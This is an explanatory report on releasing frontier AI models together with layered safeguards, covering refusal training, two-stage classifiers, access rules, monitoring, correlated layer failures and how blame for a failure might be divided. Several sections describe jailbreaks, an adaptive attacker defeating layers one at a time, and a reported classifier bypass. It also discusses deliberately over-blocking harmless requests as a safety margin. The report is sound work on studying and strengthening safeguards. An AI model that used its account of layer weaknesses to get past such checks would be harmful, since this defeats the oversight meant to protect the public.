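# Bundled release of frontier AI systems: how models and safeguards are released together, and who is accountable when a layer fails

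## What is released together, and what accountability means

In June 2026 the American company Anthropic began selling one AI model under two names, at the same price. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run critical infrastructure. When a Fable 5 user asked about a sensitive subject such as hacking, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the answer, while approved defenders using Mythos 5 got the stronger model's own answer. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the US government collaborated in the deployment of Mythos 5. Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next version, describing Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards" (quoted in Birchler, *Fable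 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are here*, 2026).

Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 conceded that, without safeguards, people could use the model's skills in areas like cybersecurity to do serious damage. The claim that Fable 5 is safe for general use is therefore about the model and everything around it. This report uses "bundled release", which is not an established term, to mean that a developer offers a model only together with a set of safeguards, access rules, monitoring and outside tests, and that the claim of safety depends on that set. Each part of the set is a layer.

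Several kinds of company help bring a model to its users. The developer trains the model. A distributor, often a cloud provider, resells access to it. A deployer builds it into a product or uses it in its own business. Any of these companies may contribute to a layer, and so may governments and outside testers.

### The layers and who holds them

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that its members typically use several safeguards as complementary layers rather than rely on any single one. It also lists methods that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, such as filtering the training data, but finds that developers currently depend more on measures that work after deployment. The table covers the five layers that matter most for a model like Fable 5, which customers use over the internet while the developer keeps the model itself.

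| Layer | What it is | Who builds it | Who runs it | Who can switch it off | Who sees it fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | Training that teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests | Developer | Nobody separately; it is part of the model | Developer, by retraining; anyone able to train the model further can wear it away | The user who gets the answer; the developer, if it reviews the traffic |
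| Classifiers | Separate AI systems, or detectors reading the model's internal activity, that flag or block dangerous requests and answers | Developer | Developer, on live traffic | Developer, for everyone or for chosen customers | The user who gets past them; hired testers; the developer, if a later check catches the case |
| Access rules | Conditions on who may use which version, and for what | Developer, sometimes in consultation with a government | Developer, with distributors where they manage the accounts | Developer | Whoever notices a shared or stolen account |
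| Monitoring | Keeping and reviewing traffic to find misuse that no single request reveals | Developer | Developer, with distributors' cooperation where they carry the traffic | Developer; a distributor that stops passing on records | Often nobody at first; later a victim or an investigator |
| External evaluators | Bodies outside the developer, public or private, that test the model or its safeguards | The evaluator designs its tests | The evaluator, within the access it has | The evaluator, by stopping; the developer, by ending voluntary access | Whoever finds what the tests missed |

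Some entries in the table need explanation. Refusal training can't simply be switched off, but it is easy to damage. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples were enough to undo it. Customers can get around access rules by lending a password or sharing a screen. External evaluators find weaknesses in the other layers, but the developer decides what to do about them unless a law or contract dictates the response.

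Nearly every row lists the developer as the party that builds the layer, operates it and controls whether it is switched on. The entries in the last column vary much more. A person who has found a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, knows that a layer has failed but has strong reasons not to report it. The developer could repair the layer but may learn of the failure only from retained traffic. This is why Anthropic made 30 days of data retention a condition of using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including when customers reach the models through another company's service.

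### From staged release to reliance on safeguards

Developers did not always keep this much control after release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the 1.5-billion version about nine months after the first, according to its own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It used the delay to watch online forums for misuse and to give four research institutions early access, some under a legal agreement and some through a secure interface. One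 of them, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, studied how extremists might use the model.

The monitoring found minimal evidence of misuse, though OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see what governments or well-resourced criminals were doing. By then others had begun to replicate the model, so withholding it was becoming less useful. Staged release had given outsiders time to study the model and the public time to adapt. But once a version was available for download, OpenAI could neither recall it nor see what people did with it.

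When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and let customers send requests through an API, a connection between their software and the model. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) named the general practice, in which developers allow controlled, arm's-length interaction with a system without handing it over. The developer has to restrict what people can do with it and stop them from escaping those restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. Nearly every layer in the table depends on this arrangement, because a developer can attach a classifier only to traffic it handles.

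Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ordered six release options by openness: fully closed, staged, hosted, API access, downloadable and fully open. More openness allows more outside research but makes risk harder to control. Solaiman wrote that controls can be added long after deployment but work best when released with the system, and that no single control is enough. This is close to the reasoning behind bundled release. Solaiman called it "unclear" who should be accountable when a system harms someone, and the earlier frameworks did little to settle the question. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that under staged release, structured access and gated access, developers make the decisions about their own interfaces. It proposes that regulators administer the tiers instead.

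Until the spring of 2025 a safeguard could fail without sinking the case for a model's safety, because developers also maintained that the model had no dangerous capability to begin with. Then they stopped saying so. A 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, traces the change through four companies:

- Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4 in May
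- OpenAI, with ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August
- Google DeepMind, with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August
- xAI, with Grok 4, released in July and reclassified in August

Each company now conceded that its strongest model might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. The case for safety then rested on the claims that safeguards stop such people from getting help through the developer's service and that security stops them from stealing the model. Security matters because anyone with a stolen copy can easily disable the safeguards.

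The evidence for these claims was uneven, according to the post, which gives one critic's assessments from August 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had published a reasonable outline of their classifier safeguards and decent evidence of their strength, though not a full case for safety. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI's claims were dubious, since its model answered direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin. The change described in the post has lasted, and the June 2026 release took it further. When a developer says its model would be dangerous without classifiers, a broken classifier undermines the central safety claim, so it matters much more who is accountable than it would for a weak model, where the same fault is a quality problem.

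### Task, cause, accountability and liability

The word "responsible" is ambiguous in this debate. Suppose a classifier misses a request for help breaking into a hospital's network, and the user then breaks in. Someone who asks who was responsible might mean at least four different things.

Some people had the task of maintaining the classifier before anything went wrong, and would have had it even if nothing ever did. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) uses "responsibility" in roughly this sense, to mean explicit obligations defined in advance.

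The user also helped cause the harm, and so did whoever decided how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. But *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that blame requires both causation and fault. An engineer who set the threshold carefully, on good evidence, may have contributed to the break-in without being at fault.

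Cooper and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, treat accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and possibly impose sanctions. The forum might be a regulator, a court, an oversight committee or, on a generous reading, the press. Anyone who calls a developer accountable therefore has to say for what, to whom and under which circumstances. If a developer publishes a frank account of the hospital case on its own website, but nobody is entitled to question it or act on it, the developer has been usefully transparent but has not been held to account in Bovens's sense.

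Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or pay a penalty. It can fall on a party that did not directly cause the harm, for instance because that party can afford to pay. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* treats liability as part of accountability. That is defensible, but for bundled release it helps to separate the two, because a company can settle a lawsuit without explaining anything, or explain itself fully to a regulator without owing the hospital anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people frequently conflate responsibility with liability, and that focusing narrowly on who must pay leaves out much that is useful, especially answerability.

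The four can fall on different parties even in a simple accident. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter and Ryan, 2023) introduces a way to draw such relationships as a network and applies it to an invented case, a fatal collision between a crewless ship under AI control and a crewed one. A bundle of safeguards involves more parties, some of which never deal with each other.

### The problem of many hands

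When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to hold any one of them to account. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that government officials contribute to a decision in so many different ways that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each person caused and whether they acted willingly and knowingly.

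Thompson (2014) acknowledges a limit to that method in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*. After an oil spill or a financial crisis, everything that individuals did wrong may still not add up to the size of the disaster. Part of Thompson's answer is to describe the failure more specifically. Even if nobody counts as the cause of "the environmental harm", particular people plainly did skip the usual precautions in drilling the well. By contrast, the official commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and its report used phrases such as "information was not shared", from which readers could not learn who had failed to share it or which office needed redesigning.

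Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996, and Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later updated her account for machine learning. They describe the problem at four levels. No one person in a company makes all the decisions about a product. Separate teams write separate parts and add software from outside. Finished systems depend on other systems, and all of them run on hardware that can also fail. A bundled release fits this description well. One team may train the refusals and another the classifiers, while a cloud provider carries the traffic and a deployer writes the model's instructions.

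Nissenbaum named three further barriers to accountability: treating "bugs" as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. The Fable 5 announcement comes close to the first. In it, Anthropic wrote that it is probably impossible to rule out every universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens a whole class of harmful behaviour. That may well be true, but it could also serve as an excuse for any particular jailbreak. Cooper and colleagues observe that an error once thought unavoidable starts to look negligent when better tools and norms arrive. Anthropic set itself the more testable goal of making the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. A forum could ask whether it met that goal.

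Papers disagree about how bad the problem is for AI. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), general-purpose models make it worse because the developer's work is further from the eventual harm, more specialised companies stand in between, and the boundaries between them are less clear. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) is more optimistic. It compares a language model to a die with a vast number of sides, whose odds the developer shaped by deliberate choices, and argues that the randomness of any one answer makes responsibility a matter of degree but does not remove it. In one of its examples, a chatbot fails to flag a prompt about a school shooting followed by searches for a particular school's map and for local gun shops. Responsibility then shifts from the model's developer towards the company that designed the chat interface,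 cut the memory between turns and deployed it without safeguards.

Grading of this kind needs a record of who controlled what. Bundled release makes it easier to separate responsibility between companies, at least where a developer sells directly to users, because a single company builds and runs almost every layer. Resellers and business customers complicate this. Individual contributions are hardest to separate inside the developer. For that situation, Thompson proposed appointing particular people in advance to oversee the structure, so that if they neglect it everyone knows whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the failure. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the safeguards at length but names no person or office with the authority to lift them.

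## How layers combine, and how a failure can be divided among them

Developers stack safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses, which engineers call defence in depth. The case for it is mostly arithmetic. Suppose refusal training misses 20% of attacks, a classifier misses 10%, and monitoring that can still interrupt an attack misses 5%. If the three fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the others, the share of attacks that gets past all three is 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%, compared with 5% for the best single layer.

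The benefit of combining layers depends almost entirely on whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the techniques are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same conditions, the combined failure rate stays at one in ten and nine of them add nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth," and developers seldom publish how independent they think their own layers are.

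A simple formula covers the middle ground. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, adds a term for common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness defeats several layers at once. For three layers the formula becomes

P = c + (1 − c) × m₁ × m₂ × m₃

where P is the chance that an attack succeeds, c is the chance that the common cause defeats everything, and each m is a layer's own miss rate when the common cause is absent.

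Suppose c is 1% in the invented example. Then P is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, eleven times the earlier figure. About ten in eleven successful attacks come through the shared weakness. Adding a fourth layer that misses 10% of attacks but has the same weakness would lower P only to 1.01%. Halving c instead would lower P to 0.6%.

Attackers can also try more than once. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10% if the layers are independent and about 67% with the common cause. These figures treat each attempt as an independent draw, so they describe many unconnected attackers better than a single person, who gets through on the first attempt if they already know the shared weakness.

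False alarms also accumulate across layers. If each of three layers independently blocks 1% of harmless requests, the stack blocks 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Among a million requests that include 100 attacks, it would stop about 99 attacks and nearly 30,000 harmless requests. The more the layers' false alarms overlap, the closer the figure falls to 1%. Similarity between layers, which makes them miss the same attacks, therefore also reduces false alarms. A developer that judges its safeguards by customers' complaints could mistake a highly correlated stack for a well-tuned one.

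### Why one developer's layers tend to fail together

Software engineers learned in the 1980s that programs built separately can still fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that experiment and a recent repeat, in which five AI coding agents, running 23 models between them, wrote 48 versions of the original program. These versions also had substantial failures in common. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, which suggests that one strong model may be a less reliable check on another.

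The layers of a bundled release have even more in common. A developer may train its model's refusals and its classifier on examples of the same dangerous topics, so that a request unlike any of the examples gets past both. If one team decides what an attack looks like, its blind spots end up in every layer. The layers also run on one company's systems, where a single faulty update or stolen administrator account could disable several of them. Commercial pressure can also weaken several layers at once, since a company in a hurry may both loosen its classifier and shorten its outside tests. Dung and Mai put a low willingness or ability to pay for safety first on their list of weaknesses that different techniques might share. Their analysis covers seven methods of training or designing safe models, not the whole bundle, and they conclude only tentatively that many of the weaknesses overlap.

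Layers can fail together even if they share no parts, because some attacks are hard for any layer to catch. Suppose that one attack in ten is hard, that two layers each miss 55% of the hard attacks and 5% of the rest, and that within each group of attacks they fail independently. Each layer then misses 10% of all attacks, and both miss the same attack 3.25% of the time, more than three times the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates.

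*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks that allow or block an AI agent's proposed actions before they reach its tools. Of the 1,119 labelled actions in the test, 560 should have been blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their misses were independent, the pair would have missed 1.1%, but it missed 5.2%. Pairing one of the judges with 174 fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the pair missed 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent.

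A layer's own score was also a poor guide to what it added to the stack. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but stacks of three judges already stopped every additional dangerous action it caught. This supports the advice in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* to build protections on different technologies, signal paths and power sources. For AI, that might mean pairing a model with fixed rules, or giving two layers different administrators.

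Yang's result has limits. Depending on the method, shared difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the link between the judges' errors, so it is unclear how much replacing one judge with a different kind of model would weaken that link. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of less familiar cases. The test also included no attackers who adapted to the checks, although someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

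An adaptive attacker may be able to get past the layers one at a time, so that the attempts needed add up instead of multiplying. In the invented example, a person guessing at random would need about 1,000 attempts on average to get past three independent layers at once. An attacker who can tell which layer stopped a request, and can keep a trick that works on one layer while searching for one that works on the next, would need about 5 attempts for the refusals, 10 for the classifier and 20 for the monitoring, or 35 in total. Hiding which layer acted makes this harder.

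The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test safeguards individually and together, partly because parts that work correctly alone can have new weaknesses when combined. Tests of single layers give the m's in the formula, but estimating c requires an attack on the whole stack.

### When more protection produces less

In these examples an extra layer is at worst useless, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that it can do harm. After the September 11 attacks led American nuclear sites to add guards, he warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. He gave three reasons: common-cause failure, shirking, and overcompensation (a form of overconfidence).

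Farnam Street's web article *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, which quotes Sagan at length, gives an example from aviation. An additional jet engine may keep an aircraft flying when the others stop, but it may also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures would destroy the other engines. If each engine had a 10% chance of failing, which is far higher than for any real engine, an aircraft with one engine would lose all power 10% of the time. With two engines this would fall to 8.2%, but with three it would rise to 11.5%. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

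AI safeguards only partly resemble engines. When a classifier fails, it usually just lets a request through, and the model can still refuse. The comparison is closer for layers that require people to have special access. Sagan worried that a larger guard force was more likely to include someone working for the attackers. Similarly, an attacker might bribe or impersonate an outside tester who receives a version without safeguards, or an employee who can lift a block for a vetted customer, and each additional person with such access adds to that risk.

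The nuclear security scholar Matthew Bunn replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that more guards can also help against insiders, because a larger force can require two people to be present wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe. A developer could likewise require two people's approval before anyone lifts a safeguard.

Shirking happens when people put in less effort because they expect others to make up for it. A classifier can't shirk, but the engineers who maintain it might if the model also refuses. *Redundancy and Reliability* describes a formal model in which each new team member leads all the others to put in less effort, so a larger team can be less reliable. A larger team need not be less reliable if a small drop in effort saves each member a lot of work, because nobody then has reason to reduce their effort much.

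In the invented example, if all three teams let their miss rates double, 0.8% of attacks get through. The miss rates would have to rise to about 3.7 times their original level before the three layers together did worse than the best one working properly. Shirking alone is therefore unlikely to make three layers worse than one, though it can waste much of their benefit.

Sagan assumed that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, which starts at 75%, so a force of six is worthless. Bunn similarly pointed out that if each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of what remains, the force never collapses. If the reduction is 5%, the force soon becomes almost perfectly effective as guards are added. No public data showed which assumption was right.

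Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. With infiltration by insiders, security worsened as the guard force grew, and shirking aggravated the effect. Overcompensation alone did not reverse the security gains from adding guards, but it left the system more exposed to infiltration. The model kept the capacity to supervise guards fixed as their number rose, and this assumption partly explains the result. For a developer, the equivalent mistake would be granting more special access without hiring anyone to oversee it.

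Overconfidence carries over best. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened two rubber seals, called O-rings, in a booster joint and both failed. The second seal was a backup for the first. On the eve of the launch, four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer first favoured a delay, then changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup. Other accounts blame pressure to launch, or a gradual drift in what engineers accepted as safe, and both are compatible with Sagan's explanation.

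Developers now release models that they concede would be dangerous without safeguards, relying on the safeguards to offset the added capability. This can be sensible, but only if they have measured the protection correctly. In the invented example, a developer that assumes independence believes its safeguards cut successful attacks a thousandfold, when the common cause limits the cut to about ninetyfold. Suppose its new model could do 500 times as much harm as the old one. With safeguards, the new model would be more than five times as dangerous as the old one without them, but the developer would think it was half as dangerous.

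Bunn also objected to measuring "effectiveness" without naming the threat, since guards who can beat three attackers may lose to ten. Similarly, a claim that a classifier misses 5% of attacks could be accurate for people pasting in jailbreaks they found online and worthless for a paid team with a month to work. American nuclear sites must plan for an attack of specified size and skill, and mock attackers then test whether the guards can stop it. Bunn recommended collecting data from these exercises, but conceded that guards who know they are in a test may behave better than usual.

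### Scoring the failures

In the earlier example, a user got a model's help to break into a hospital's network. Suppose the model should have refused, the classifier should have blocked the request, and monitoring should have caught the account, and that any one of these would have prevented the break-in. The user is plainly to blame, but how much of the remaining blame belongs to each failed layer?

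The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a score for how responsible an event is for an outcome. An event that did not help cause the outcome scores 0. One that did scores 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on that event. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each scores 1/6.

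In the hospital case, repairing any one layer prevents the break-in without any other change, so k is 0 and each of the three failed layers scores 1. The scores add up to 3 because each measures how critical a failure was, not its share of a fixed total. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

The Shapley value does produce shares. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, and *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) applies it to blame. In a simplified version that ignores uncertainty and costs, the parties join a group one at a time, and each party's share of the blame is the amount it adds to the group's power to prevent the harm, averaged over every possible order of joining. In the hospital case, the first layer to join could have prevented the break-in alone, so the later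 ones add nothing. Each of the three layers comes first in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the blame.

Friedenberg and Halpern defend this rule by proving that it is the only one that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the whole group's blame, a party's share doesn't depend on its name, and a party never gets a smaller share in one case than in another if its contribution to every possible group is at least as large.

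Now suppose the attacker had two ways in, either of which was enough. An employee had wrongly given the attacker's account the version with lifted safeguards, and a faulty update had switched off the classifier on the ordinary version. Correcting only one mistake would have left the other way in open. Each mistake becomes decisive after one change, the correction of the other, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2. The Shapley value is also 1/2 for each party, because whichever joins second completes the repair.

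The two rules again give different results if monitoring also failed when it could have stopped the attacker on either route. One rule gives monitoring a score of 1 and each of the two mistakes still 1/2, while the Shapley value gives monitoring 2/3 and each mistake 1/6.

Both rules can create the wrong incentives. Under Chockler and Halpern's rule, a developer that leaves five weaknesses, each enough for the attack to succeed, gets a score of only 1/5 for each one. Under the Shapley value, the result depends on whether the parties are layers or companies. If a developer runs two of the three failed layers in the hospital case and a cloud provider runs the third, the developer's share is two thirds when counted by layer but half when counted by company, since either company could have prevented the harm.

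Some philosophers would deny that shares must add up to the whole. Friedenberg and Halpern cite D. E. Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, with no definite portion due to each. Thompson similarly observes that individual wrongs may not add up to the size of a disaster.

Neither basic rule takes account of what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given their beliefs before acting. Suppose the classifier team knew of a gap but thought monitoring had only a 10% chance of missing an attack that exploited the gap. Based on those beliefs, the team's degree of blame is 0.1. If it should have known that monitoring had the same blind spot and would miss 60% of such attacks, its degree of blame is 0.6. The main dispute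 after a failure can therefore be over an unexamined assumption that the layers fail independently.

Friedenberg and Halpern also reduce blame when preventing the harm would have been costly. They take the amount by which a group could have lowered the chance of harm, multiply it by (N − extra cost)/N, and then apply the Shapley value. A larger N gives cost less weight. In their example, a committee of seven votes down a bill that all its members wanted to pass. A member who could have switched sides at a cost of 2,000 has a degree of blame of 0.073, while a member with the same beliefs and a cost of 500 has a degree of 0.120.

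Their method also addresses the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose 100 fishermen all overfish a lake that overfishing by any ten would ruin. Each can truthfully say that their own restraint would have changed nothing, but the group is still to blame if its members could easily have agreed on limits. A developer and a cloud provider that could easily have shared records of suspicious accounts are in a similar position.

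Neither calculation includes duty. An outside researcher who noticed the gap and kept quiet gets the same score as a contractor whose job was to watch for it, because both were equally able to prevent the break-in, even though only the contractor neglected a duty. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that courts may also consider how far each party departed from a legal norm, but they leave that for later work. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a definition of cause that takes account of what is normal, which could help distinguish the researcher from the contractor once somebody has established the norm. Even then, a court might not divide liability according to the shares, since American law sometimes lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers.

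## Refusal training, classifiers and fallback models

Suppose a user asks Claude Fable 5 to find a weakness in a company's login page and write code that exploits it. A security tester working for the company and an attacker could send the same request. The model's training may lead it to decline. If the model doesn't decline, a classifier may still block the answer, and the user then gets either a refusal or a reply from a weaker model.

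### The model's own refusals

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it harmful requests and rewarding safe replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this training for a model released in September 2026, the first that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity on its own scale. The rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. For biology, OpenAI trained Astra on real traffic, invented conversations and mixtures of the two. For cybersecurity, it added simulated computer environments, because a model that runs commands can cause harm even when its text is harmless. OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks written by automated attackers.

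OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested the models without their classifiers, so the figures measure only the models' own refusals.

The comparison favors Astra because attack programs wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the set is full of tricks likely to work on a model like Sol. The effect is extreme in biology, where Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk jailbreaks and Astra refused 97.3%. Yet on a broader test that mixed production, synthetic and red-team prompts, Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe biology requests. The best evidence of real progress is that half the jailbreak prompts came from an attack program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Even so, results on old attacks can't show how well Astra would resist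 new ones written for it. At an 8.5% failure rate, someone who tried ten unrelated prompts would also have a 59% chance of getting at least one through.

Fable 5 has refusal training too, but it is the same model as Mythos 5, so the difference between them has to come from outside the model. If Anthropic had trained the model to refuse everything that Fable 5 blocks, Mythos 5 would refuse those requests from approved defenders too. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by training a second, stricter boundary into Astra, which the company switches on for accounts it considers higher risk. Astra then declines most dual-use cyber work (work that could help attackers or defenders) that it would normally do.

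### Classifiers in two stages

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). It also restricted help with building frontier AI models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the cyber safeguards. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. Whether the conversation is blocked depends on both results.

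Anthropic modelled this on its earlier research. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that combining probes with separate classifiers improved performance. A conversation may look harmless for a long time and become harmful only with later context, so the researchers trained the probes to give most weight to the words that matter most for the verdict. This lets a probe pass a harmless opening with high confidence. The researchers also wanted to limit the computing required. Even before adding probes, they had built a system that was about as robust as their existing classifier but added less than a fifth as much computing.

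Screening in stages saves money and reduces false alarms, but it doesn't reduce misses. Suppose the probe misses 1% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless requests, and the second classifier misses 5% of the attacks it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless requests it receives. The expensive second classifier has to read only about a tenth of the traffic, and the pair blocks just 0.5% of harmless requests. But together they miss 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%, of attacks, which is more than either stage would miss alone. The pair should therefore count as a single layer when miss rates are multiplied across layers. A better rule for combining the verdicts might help, but it couldn't catch an attack that the probe never passed on.

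Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on exchanges that broke its rules, along with variations resembling the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then kept adding attacks found by automated red-teamers, programs that search for ways past the safeguards. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by AI agents, since these make large-scale abuse possible.

Anthropic checked the result on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, on average after 27 of a possible 300 turns. That rate is excellent, but a real attacker would disguise the purpose of the work, which these tasks don't do. A model can also do a good deal of work before the safeguards react. That work may be worth little to an attacker, because Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber evaluations when the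 classifiers were set to block.

OpenAI safeguards Astra in a similar way. Fast classifiers check every conversation for biological, chemical or cyber topics. If any classifier flags a conversation, a slower "safety reasoner" sorts the answer into OpenAI's threat categories and blocks it if the risk is high. In higher-risk uses, detectors also monitor Astra's activations as it writes. When they find a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses delivery of the text to the user while a separate check examines it, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI has to train new detectors for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

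OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. Both still follow the same OpenAI policy on what counts as harmful.

### Where Anthropic draws the line

After training a classifier, a developer still has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the system blocks it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list, in four categories, of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block.

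| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; malware development | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-ins to test defences; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
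| Benign use | Debugging; installing patches; log analysis; responding to an attack | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

The request about the login page is high-risk dual use, so Fable 5 should block it whoever sends it. Anthropic acknowledges that such work is part of a security professional's day, and that its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't check either, because an attacker can claim to be an authorised professional. Better classifiers won't solve this without some way of verifying users.

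Whether finding a particular flaw counts as high-risk depends on what other companies' models can do. A request that belongs in the blocked category today may therefore belong in a milder one after a competitor's next release, and Anthropic then has to notice the change and retrain the classifier.

The safety margin consists of requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose even though they are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin is also a buffer against jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a user slightly past the classifier opens up only the requests in the margin, most of which would have done no damage.

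In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a bypass that Anthropic put in this minor class. Anthropic still trained a new classifier against it. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

At launch, the margin in biology and chemistry covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Six teams is a small sample, but the result suggested that the model could make up for scarce expertise, and Anthropic feared a weapons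 programme would use it that way.

Two months later Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution" (the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content), consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. People asking about symptoms or lab results should now usually get Fable 5's own answer. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, according to Anthropic.

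A developer can make fallbacks rarer by making the classifier better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or by loosening its threshold, but loosening the threshold also lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic attributes the change to better discrimination, but it doesn't say how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, only that it still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Readers therefore can't tell how much protection, if any, Anthropic gave up for the 85% reduction.

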